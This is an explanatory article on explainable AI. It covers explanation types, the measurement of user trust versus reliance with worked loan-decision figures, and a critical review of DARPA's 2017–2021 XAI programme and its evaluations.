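# Which AI explanations improve user trust, and what broad funding of explainable AI research has shown

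## Kinds of explanation, and how trust and reliance are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on how to explain AI systems' outputs to people, or how to build systems whose workings people can understand for themselves. It draws on computer science, psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Interest grew quickly in the 2010s. Machine-learning models had begun to be used in decisions about medical diagnosis, credit and bail, often with calculations too large for anyone to follow, and European data-protection law had raised the question of whether people have a right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them.

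Much of the field has assumed that explanations make people trust AI more. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the experiments and described the evidence for this as mixed. It also pointed out that an explanation can help by showing a user that an output rests on sound reasons or by exposing an output that does not. An explanation that exposes errors well should lower trust in a faulty system, so a rise in trust is not by itself a success. It matters just as much whether users follow the system more often and whether they get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

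### One loan decision, five explanations

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to advise its loan officers, who make the final decisions. An applicant asks to borrow $20,000. She earns $42,000 a year, already owes $18,000, missed two payments in the past year and has held her job for four years. The system estimates her risk of default at 65%, compared with an average of 30% for all applicants, and recommends refusal. Researchers use very similar cases. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants accepted or rejected a series of loan requests, and each group received a different kind of explanation.

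A feature attribution shows which parts of the input most influenced the output. For this applicant, it might show that missed payments raised the predicted risk by 25 percentage points and existing debt by 17, while her income lowered it by 4 and her years in the job by 3. The net increase of 35 points is the gap between her 65% risk and the average of 30%. Shapley values, which come from game theory, add up in this way. They are calculated by averaging how far each fact shifts the output across every possible order in which the facts could enter the calculation. LIME, another common technique, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Designers usually display attributions by highlighting words in text or colouring regions of an image. In every version, the officer learns what influenced the recommendation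 but must still judge whether it should have had that much influence.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and how they were classified. The officer might see the three past applicants most like this one, two classified as defaulters and one as a good payer. According to *Comparables XAI* (2026), such explanations are popular because lay users find individual cases intuitive. But the officer still has to judge how relevant each case is, for example when one of the defaulters owed $30,000 and the current applicant owes $18,000. Participants in the same work would accept an invented case over a real one if it was closer to the case being judged, though they trusted the invented case somewhat less.

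A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, if the loan applicant had owed $15,000 instead of $18,000, the system would have recommended approval. The idea goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The bank can give such an explanation without disclosing anything about the model's internal workings, and the applicant learns something she can act on.

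She may also draw false conclusions from the explanation. If told "$15,000", most people would assume that a debt of $12,000 would work just as well, and that the advice would still hold if their salary fell slightly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses the example of an applicant told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, and shows that both assumptions can fail when the model is complex. One remedy is to state a range, such as any debt between $9,000 and $15,000. In an experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw either the prediction alone, feature importance scores, a single-point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Only the interval version beat the prediction alone on both understanding and a behavioural test of trust.

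A transparent model is simple enough for a person to read its rules or weights and work out its output. The bank could replace its opaque system with a scorecard that starts at 50 points, subtracts 12 for each missed payment and 1 for each $1,000 of debt, adds 1 for each $2,000 of income and 2 for each year in the job, and approves applicants who score 40 or more. The applicant scores 50 − 24 − 18 + 21 + 8 = 37, so she is rejected. The officer can also work out counterfactuals from the scorecard, such as that $3,000 less debt would have brought her to 40. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum like this one into a probability. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) give it as an example of a model that managers can understand and defend to shareholders and regulators. They contrast it with deep neural networks, which nobody can understand and defend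 in this way.

Written reasons explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, such as "The applicant missed two payments this year and already owes more than 40 per cent of her annual income, so further lending looks risky." Language models produce such text fluently, but it may have little to do with the calculation that produced the recommendation. Biswas and Lin (2026) note in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that even the "reasoning" text some chatbots display does not reveal their internal computation. Users are not well placed to notice the difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed plausible long explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

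The scorecard covers every applicant, so it is called a global explanation. The attribution, the past cases, the counterfactual and the written reasons are local explanations because they concern only this applicant. An officer could read a hundred accurate local explanations and still have a poor idea of where the system tends to fail.

### Trustworthiness, stated trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. It depends on how often the system is right, on which cases it fails, and whether its makers built it to serve the user's interests or someone else's. Trust is an attitude the user holds. Most researchers use the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 article on trust in automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Stated trust is what users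 tell a researcher about that attitude, while reliance is how they act, which in the loan office means whether they accept the recommendation.

How much trust a system deserves, how much its users say they trust it, and how often they follow it can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a bank's system is right on 80 of every 100 applications, and the bank's officers rate their trust in it at 4.5 out of 7 and follow 87 of every 100 recommendations. If the vendor installs a version that is right on 90 without telling anyone, the system deserves more trust, but the officers' ratings and behavior stay the same. If the bank adds a polished explanation panel some months later, their ratings might rise to 5.2 while they accept as many recommendations as before. If files then pile up at the end of the quarter and the officers have only two minutes for each application, they might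 accept 95 of every 100 recommendations without changing their opinion of the system.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, use that result to argue that researchers should measure trust, which is an attitude, separately from reliance, which is a behaviour. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) reports that workload, time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice because they have no better option.

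Trust and reliance go together to some extent. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated with their agreement with the AI at r = 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants tended to trust the AI more if they used its explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence. One participant who used the evidence wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A high trust score may therefore be a sign that users are not checking the AI's claims, which matters if researchers hope to encourage checking.

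Much of the field therefore now aims for warranted trust, which is trust justified by the system's trustworthiness. The behavioural counterpart is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

### Asking people whether they trust the AI

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used one in 2000, for automation in general, and AI researchers have since adapted its wording. Respondents rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Many experiments use shorter questionnaires. The one in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*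 (2022) has six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". Other experiments ask a single question, which is quick but measures a complicated attitude poorly.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested whether the 12-statement questionnaire works for AI. They analysed answers from 1,485 people in the United States, each of whom had watched one video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system performed well and the other failed badly. The failing car appeared not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust scores were higher when the system performed well, and performance explained about 45% of the variation in scores. So people's answers respond to trustworthiness when the failures are this blatant, but the study did not test subtler failures,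 such as a loan model that is slightly wrong about self-employed applicants.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale, and many researchers score the questionnaire that way, reversing the five negative answers and averaging all 12. In the 2024 data, however, a single scale fitted poorly. Two related scales fitted better, though still not well on every criterion. They correlated at −0.70, whereas exact opposites would correlate at −1. A user can therefore partly trust and partly distrust a system at the same time. If an explanation raised both, the changes could cancel out in the averaged score, and the explanation would appear to have no effect.

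Trust is also hard to measure when little is at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that people can trust a model only when they have something to lose, so asking whether they trust it on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Many experiments in this field pay online participants a few cents for each correct answer. The resulting trust scores may be closer to first impressions of a product than to what a doctor or driver would call trust.

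Researchers have also used the word "trust" for different measurements. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan reported in 2019 that highlighted text and examples increased people's trust in a model that detects fake hotel reviews, measuring trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the model's prediction. In the same year, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that showing the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm did not change trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. The two findings therefore may not contradict each other.

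### Counting what people do

The simplest behavioural measure for yes/no decisions is the agreement share, the percentage of final decisions that match the AI's answer. Its flaw is that it includes decisions the AI did not influence. A loan officer who would have refused an applicant anyway still counts as agreeing with an AI that recommends refusal. The switch share avoids this by counting how often users change their own answer to the AI's after they see it. Some researchers calculate it as a percentage of all decisions and others as a percentage of those in which the user and AI first disagreed, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the user's movement towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between that figure and the user's first estimate. An officer who first puts the default risk at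 20%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25.

None of these takes account of whether the AI was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. With a right or wrong answer at each of these three points there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the user's first answer and the AI's already match, because a user who thought "refuse", saw "refuse" and answered "refuse" has given no sign of whom she relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out the same cases for the same reason. The remaining four sequences yield two ratios:

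- The correct-switch ratio, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- The hold-out ratio, which they call relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept her own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. That is unrealistic in practice, since some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. Two measures are used because a user who always follows the AI scores 1 on correct switches and 0 on holding out, while a user who always ignores it scores the reverse.

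### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a loan officer judges 100 applications with known right answers, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. The officer's first answer and the AI's advice are both right in 56 cases and both wrong in 6. Only the AI is right in 24, and only the officer in 14. On its own, the AI would therefore get 80 right, and the officer would get 70. In this example, the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

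When the AI gives advice without an explanation, she switches to its answer in 18 of the 24 cases where it is right and she is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 7 of the 14 cases where she is right and it is wrong. When the bank adds a persuasive explanation, she switches in 22 of the 24 cases but keeps her own answer in only 3 of the 14.

| Starting position | Cases | Right in the end, advice alone | Right in the end, with explanation |
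|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the officer right | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 81 |

The explanation wins four cases and loses four, and accuracy stays at 81. The other measures do not stay put.

| Measure | Advice alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Agreement with the AI | 87% | 95% |
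| Switches, out of 38 disagreements | 25 (66%) | 33 (87%) |
| Correct-switch ratio | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Hold-out ratio | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The explanation increased the officer's agreement with the recommendations but did not change her accuracy, so a researcher who measured only one of these would conclude either that it had worked or that it had done nothing. The ratios show that she has almost stopped using her own judgement. She now accepts 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 13.

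The ratios are not a complete measure of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. Both columns pass that test, because 81 is more than 80, even though the officer in the second column catches only 3 of the AI's 20 errors. The cost of the errors also matters. If approving a bad loan costs the bank ten times as much as refusing a good one, four cases won may be worth far more or less than four lost.

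Schoeffer and colleagues offer a way to separate how much people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Accepting 87 of 100 recommendations at random, the officer's rate before the explanation, would give about 72 right answers. Accepting 95 at random, her rate after it, would give about 77. Her judgement adds about nine right answers to the first figure but only four to the second. Their own index of reliance quality rises, however. At agreement levels this high, it depends only on the share of her overrides that are correct, not on how many of the AI's errors she accepts. That share rises from 7 in 13 to 3 in 5 because she now overrides so rarely.

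They also show that differences can be larger than in the loan example even when accuracy is equal. They imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two interventions that each raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. One does so by cutting the share of advice users follow from 50% to 30%, and the other by raising it to 90%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction and applies it to Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Highlighted text and a plain statement of the model's accuracy led to about the same loss from following the model too much or too little. The accuracy statement, a single percentage that is much easier to produce, did better at helping people tell which cases to leave to the model.

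The trade-off in the loan example also appears with real participants. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher correct-switch ratio than people who saw only feature attributions. They also had a lower hold-out ratio than people who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25%. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

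*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how people can appear to judge an AI's advice better when they are only following it more often. Written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased people's tendency to follow the AI about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise measured appropriate reliance.

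### The usual experiment

Schemmer and colleagues' test of their ratios is typical of these experiments. They paid 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a 12-cent bonus for each correct answer. Everyone saw an AI's prediction for each review, and a randomly assigned half also saw the words that most influenced it, highlighted by LIME. After two practice reviews with feedback, each person judged 16 more without feedback, answering once before seeing the AI's prediction and once after, and then rated four statements about trust.

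| | Advice alone | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-switch ratio | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Hold-out ratio | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting made people more willing to take good advice and did not clearly make them more likely to follow bad advice. Their trust ratings did not reflect this change, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed it. The effect was modest, since the rise in correct switches was right at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05) and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ reliably.

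Random assignment matters because people who choose to read explanations probably differ from people who skip them. They may be more careful, or already more suspicious of the system. Assigning people at random evens out such differences across reasonably large groups, so researchers can attribute any remaining difference between the groups to the explanation.

The choice of control group matters as much. If Schemmer and colleagues had compared explained advice with no AI at all, any difference could have come from the advice itself. Comparing explained advice with unexplained advice isolates the effect of the explanation. Adding a group with no AI shows whether the advice helps in the first place, and the loan experiment described earlier included both control groups. Researchers have not always chosen control groups carefully, or at least have not always reported them carefully. In their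 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

Choosing the cases involves a compromise between including enough AI errors to study and resembling real use. The hotel-review model was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of the 16 that each person saw. A natural mix would have produced about two errors per person, too few to measure how anyone handles them. But the selection meant that participants worked with an adviser no better than chance, and nobody had told them how accurate it was. People may well respond differently to frequent errors than to rare ones. Some experiments depart further from real use by asking participants to guess the AI's output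 instead of making a decision, and results from this proxy task can mislead.

Researchers also choose when to show the AI's advice. In the answer-first design, which psychologists took from older research on how people use human advisers, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a trial in which the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes/no prediction and rates her confidence from 1 to 7. She then sees the AI's prediction with a written explanation, picks out the features it mentioned to show that she has read it, and gives a final prediction and a new confidence rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, covers 22 studies, 20 of which ask for the user's answer first.

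The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and ask for one answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this, arguing that many people who work with AI never write down their own opinion beforehand, and that those who do may cling to it. If so, experiments that ask participants for their own answer first will understate how readily people defer to an AI at work.

In the loan example, a single-answer design would not record how the AI changed the officer's decisions. Suppose a researcher knows only that the AI was right in 80 cases, the officer agreed with it in 87, and she was right in 81. The researcher can work out that she accepted right advice 74 times and wrong advice 13 times, and rejected right advice 6 times and wrong advice 7 times. But these totals don't show that the 74 include 56 cases in which she needed no help and 18 in which the AI changed her mind. Researchers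 can't calculate the correct-switch and hold-out ratios without her first answer. They can still compare how often randomly assigned groups accept right and wrong advice, which is often enough to tell whether an explanation improved people's judgement or only their compliance.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have no first answer from the user, no control group and no agreed right answer. Biswas and Lin studied logs of real conversations with chatbots and classified what users wrote after an answer they could have questioned. In 28.7% of 368,644 such replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on. The logs do not record whether anyone opened a source or looked something up elsewhere, or show whether the users who objected were right.

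## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017–2021

Between 2017 and 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, paid eleven teams to build AI systems that explain themselves and to test the explanations on people. About 12,700 people took part. The programme yields fewer firm answers about which explanations improve trust than its size suggests, because DARPA dropped the common tests that would have let anyone compare the teams, and because its closing summaries give most of their lessons without the supporting numbers.

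### What DARPA assumed

DARPA began planning the programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the need for explanations to AI's success. Older systems reasoned with symbols and rules, so they could print a record of their steps, but they cost too much to build and failed in real conditions. Machine learning worked far better but left no such record. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning more accurate and decision trees easier to explain.

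The next day, the programme's manager graphed this for applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), plotting more than a dozen techniques by accuracy and explainability. The explainability axis was labelled "notional", and the field had no agreed unit for it. DARPA's response to the supposed trade-off was to fund techniques at many points on the graph, so that developers who needed high accuracy could choose a more explainable kind of deep learning, and those who needed clear reasons could choose a more accurate transparent model.

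DARPA also assumed that explanations would lead users to trust AI systems appropriately, which was part of the programme's stated goal. The intended users were people like an intelligence analyst whose software raises many false alarms, or an operator who must decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Gunning illustrated such a user facing an AI system of the time with questions like "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A second picture showed the same user with an explainable system, thinking "I know when to trust you." The research was meant to discover how explanations would bring about that change.

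DARPA described the aim differently in its February 2018 funding request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*. There it argued that AI must explain itself before developers, users and senior leaders will "feel confident enough to deploy and use" it. The two aims can conflict, since a good explanation may lead officers to shelve a faulty system.

DARPA's February 2018 budget document lists $11.1 million for the programme in fiscal year 2017. The next year's edition, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total is about $73 million if DARPA received and spent the whole 2020 request, excluding the programme's last months, which fell in fiscal 2021. Gunning had told applicants to expect 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each,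 which is consistent with these figures.

### Twelve teams and an evaluator

DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Work began in May 2017, with 18 months for demonstrations and 30 months for further development and testing.

DARPA required each development team to include both machine-learning researchers and specialists in how people use computers, because it thought the combination was more likely to produce breakthroughs. The teams worked on two kinds of problem that mattered to the military, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, a system sorts through images, video or text and recommends items to an analyst. In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone learns how to act, and an operator decides when to use it. Three teams worked on both, three on autonomy alone and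 five on data analytics alone.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe what each team was building by the first evaluations in late 2018.

| Lead organisation | Source of the explanations | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Neural networks that give or reveal reasons for their outputs | Driving, a strategy game, questions about images |
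| Charles River Analytics | Causal models learned by experimenting on a network | Pedestrian detection, Atari games |
| UCLA | Graphs of a scene's parts, events and causes | Camera networks, robots in virtual reality |
| Oregon State University | Programs in which neural networks fill in selected choices | Real-time strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Models of a drone's task knowledge in human terms | Simulated drone flights |
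| Carnegie Mellon University | Readable rules of action for systems that learn by trial and error | Games, mobile robots, simulated driving |
| SRI International | Highlighted evidence with written justifications | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons matched to familiar concepts | Questions about images and video |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, including decision trees | Activities in cooking videos |
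| Texas A&M University | Simple models trained to mimic complex ones | News and social media |
| Rutgers University | Training examples chosen to teach the user | Images, text and film events |

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. Its members were Clancey, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

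### Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA grouped the techniques it wanted under three strategies. *Deep explanation* means changing or adding to a neural network so that it learns features people can name or produces reasons along with its answers. *Interpretable models* are built with a structure that people can follow. *Model induction* means experimenting on a finished model and inferring a simpler one that behaves roughly the same way. DARPA's example of model induction was LIME, the feature-attribution technique.

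Raytheon BBN's system for answering questions about images used deep explanation. Each artificial neuron in its network responds more strongly to some visual patterns than to others, and the researchers labelled individual neurons with the things they respond to. One might respond to wheels and another to handlebars. When the network identifies a bicycle, the system uses the labels of the active neurons to write a sentence saying that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It can also highlight the parts of the photograph that activated those neurons, retrieve supporting cases from the training data and rule out alternatives such as a motorcycle. The sentence is based on what happened inside the network, whereas a chatbot's written reasons may not be. But its accuracy depends on the labels. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the stated reason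 may be false even when the answer is right.

The University of Texas at Dallas worked on interpretable models, using tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and in which exact probabilities are practical to compute. One task was to recognise what a cook is doing in a video. A much simplified model might check whether a knife is in view and whether it is touching a vegetable. Suppose that both were true in 50 training clips, and that 45 of them showed slicing. The model would then give a new clip in which both are true a 90% probability of slicing, and those two facts would be the explanation. A user who can see that the cook is peeling can find which check led to the error. The Dallas interface let users correct the model and add their own background knowledge.

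Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, used a form of model induction. Its method starts from concepts that a user would recognise, looks for how a neural network represents them, and runs the network repeatedly with each concept present and then removed. If removing the legs from pictures of pedestrians cut a detector's success from 95% to 60%, while removing the pavement changed nothing, the method would record that legs affect detection and pavement does not. It builds a causal model from many such experiments and presents the result as a short narrative. Because each experiment changes only one thing, the method can distinguish a cause of the output from something that tends to appear alongside it.

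### Teaching radiologists by example

Gunning and Aha also list the Rutgers project under model induction, though it showed users examples rather than a simplified model. Working with GE Healthcare, the Rutgers team explained the output of a neural network that checks X-rays for pneumothorax. Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is a common battlefield injury.

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, treat explanation as a kind of teaching. A teacher who already knows the answer picks examples from which a pupil will work it out. Their method, Bayesian Teaching, does this by computer:

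1. Take the X-ray in question and the network's verdict on it, for example that a pneumothorax is present.
2. Draw four X-rays at random from the training data: a pneumothorax that the network found, a healthy lung that it cleared, a false alarm and a miss. Do this 10,000 times.
3. For each set of four, train a simulated pupil on those images alone, and record the probability it gives to a pneumothorax in the X-ray in question.
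4. Show the doctor a set from which the pupil reaches the network's verdict with near certainty, to within one in a million.

The rule behind this is P(D | Θ) ∝ P(Θ | D) × P(D), where D is a set of examples and Θ is the verdict to teach. P(Θ | D) is the probability that the pupil reaches the verdict after seeing the examples, and P(D) is any preference the teacher has in advance for certain sets. Folke and colleagues gave all sets of the required form the same P(D), so the choice depended only on the pupil's response.

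The simulated learner has the same architecture as the network and is not a model of a radiologist. From the four images, it learns the last step of the diagnosis, the rule that turns a map of suspicious pixels into a yes or no. Images that teach this learner may not teach a doctor, so the team needed to test them on people.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. For each of eight X-rays, they made their own diagnosis and then studied four examples, each with the true diagnosis, the network's diagnosis and a heat map of the regions the network flagged as suspicious. They then saw the heat map for the original X-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis. On average they were right 6 times out of 8, and nobody scored below 5. The network misdiagnosed four of the eight X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the network had too would have scored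 only 4.

Turek, the programme's last manager, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021, that radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the four examples helped. The heat map shows the pixel-by-pixel probabilities that the network uses to compute its output, so a participant who saw a bright patch could guess that the output would be "pneumothorax" without having learned anything from the examples. The study also had no group that made predictions without explanations.

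In later rounds, the participants saw the network's output and chose whether to certify the network for similar images. They were more likely to certify it when it was right than when it was wrong. Certifying the network is closer to real reliance than guessing its output is. But the participants were doctors who could read the X-rays themselves, so they could recognize a wrong output and withhold certification without needing an explanation. Because there were only eight participants and they always saw at least a heat map, the study can't separate what the explanations added from what the doctors already knew.

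### How the programme measured success

The psychology team supplied the theory behind the evaluations. Starting from a literature review by Mueller and colleagues, the team developed a model of how explanations affect users. In this model, the user receives a recommendation and an explanation, and the explanation revises their mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works and where it fails. A better mental model improves the user's performance with the system, and their initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust and then appropriate use.

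In this model, appropriate trust depends on learning something true about the system. A user who feels reassured but understands no more than before trusts the system without the understanding that would justify it. The team also argued that users must explore a system's boundary cases, including ways to fool a neural network, to judge when to doubt it. A single highlighted image would rarely meet that standard.

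Gunning and Aha list five measures based on the model, to go alongside ordinary tests of each system's accuracy.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance |
| Explanation satisfaction | How complete, accurate and useful users think it is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
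| Task performance | Whether users do better at the job the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to accept the system's advice and when not to |

The Rutgers prediction test measures mental models, while the Rutgers certification test comes closer to the last row. The 2016 version of the framework also offered "extra credit" for correctability, which covered whether users could identify and correct a system's errors.

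Gunning and Aha planned four experimental conditions:

- **With explanation:** people use the explainable system and see an explanation for every output.
- **Without explanation:** people use the same system but see only its outputs.
- **Partial explanation:** people see explanations with some parts missing, so that researchers can tell which parts matter.
- **Control:** people use the best available system of the ordinary, unexplained kind.

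One of the two conditions without explanations is used to test whether the explanations help, and the other, the control, is used to test whether the explainable system is worth having instead of the best opaque one. Suppose that an explainable system is right 80% of the time, and that its users make correct decisions 82% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The explanations have helped, but if the best opaque system is right 92% of the time and its users make correct decisions 91% of the time, users would still be better off with the opaque system.

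In 2016 DARPA also planned for the teams to choose their own problems in the first phase and move to common ones, set by the evaluator, in the second. Gunning told applicants to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and suggested that good problems might grow into an open international competition. The plan was never carried out. In a 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, the programme's managers and its chief evaluator wrote that it "quickly became clear" that a variety of approaches across many domains would be more valuable. However, in its March 2019 budget document DARPA was still planning tests on government-selected problems for fiscal 2020, so this cannot have become clear very quickly.

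Nobody can use the programme's results to rank the eleven methods, because the teams tested them in different ways. One team tested explanations on X-rays and another on a strategy game, with different people, AI systems and measures. If the strategy-game team reports a larger improvement, the cause could be its explanations, its task or its players.

The evaluators checked the quality of each team's experiments instead of using common problems. Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory led the development of an explanation scoring system, which rated a study's task, domain, explanations, interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. Despite its name, the system scored the design of a study, not how well the explanation worked. A careful experiment that found no benefit could get a high score, as it should, but comparing two teams' high scores would not show which had the better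 explanation.

The programme held three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second. Of the 12,700 participants, about 1,900 took part with a researcher guiding them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. With that many participants, researchers can detect small effects, but most of the participants were not doctors, analysts or drone operators, and had little to lose if they trusted a system too much.

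### What the programme reported

Turek condensed the user studies into six takeaways on a single slide and gave no effect size for any of them. The slide cites only one evaluation report, which dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase.

| Takeaway | Evidence that can be linked to it |
|---|---|
| Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions | Summary statement only |
| Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help | Summary statement; the Charles River study took this into account in its design |
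| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and particularly in edge cases | Summary statement; earlier Rutgers work supports it for heat maps only |
| The mental effort of interpreting explanations can hurt performance | Summary statement only |
| Measures can change over time | Summary statement only |
| Letting users give a system advice raises trust beyond explanations alone | Published Berkeley studies of a self-driving car |

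The finding that people preferred decisions with explanations is the least informative of these, because it only concerns satisfaction. People can like an explanation that makes their own decisions worse.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the Charles River team's final experiment, in which people played a custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, with AI helpers. Players chose when to use the helper. The researchers made the game hard enough for the AI to be useful, and gave the AI both strengths and weaknesses so that players had a reason to learn when to rely on it. Players' mental models and their joint performance with the AI improved when they received explanations, but the researchers found no significant improvement in either without them.

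*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* offers the best support among these accounts for the psychology team's view that explanations improve understanding, which in turn improves performance. Its researchers report that players began with "impressively wrong mental models", and that better mental models led to better teamwork. However, a significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the groups differ, and the paper does not give the size of either improvement. It also does not compare easy and hard versions of the game, so it shows that explanations can help in a difficult task, but not that they helped because the task was difficult.

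The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong would matter most for appropriate reliance if it held generally. Rutgers had earlier tested its methods on people without medical training, using everyday photographs. Folke and colleagues report that heat maps helped those people detect the AI's errors, while examples helped them recognise when it was right. Rutgers gave its radiologists both kinds of explanation for this reason. The claim may therefore be true of one kind of explanation and false of another, which an average over eleven teams' methods would hide.

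The slide includes no study or figure to support the takeaway about mental effort, and doesn't specify how much effort is too much. The takeaway is plausible, since an operator with ten seconds to act may lose more by reading an explanation than she gains from it. The takeaway that measures change over time is a useful warning about short experiments, because a user's trust after 20 minutes may differ from her trust after a month. The slide doesn't specify which measures changed, or in which direction.

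The Berkeley team let people give a self-driving car instructions in words and found that this improved trust beyond what explanations achieved. The programme's managers singled out this finding as "intriguing" in their retrospective. The car's ability to take advice resembles the correctability that DARPA had listed as extra credit in 2016.

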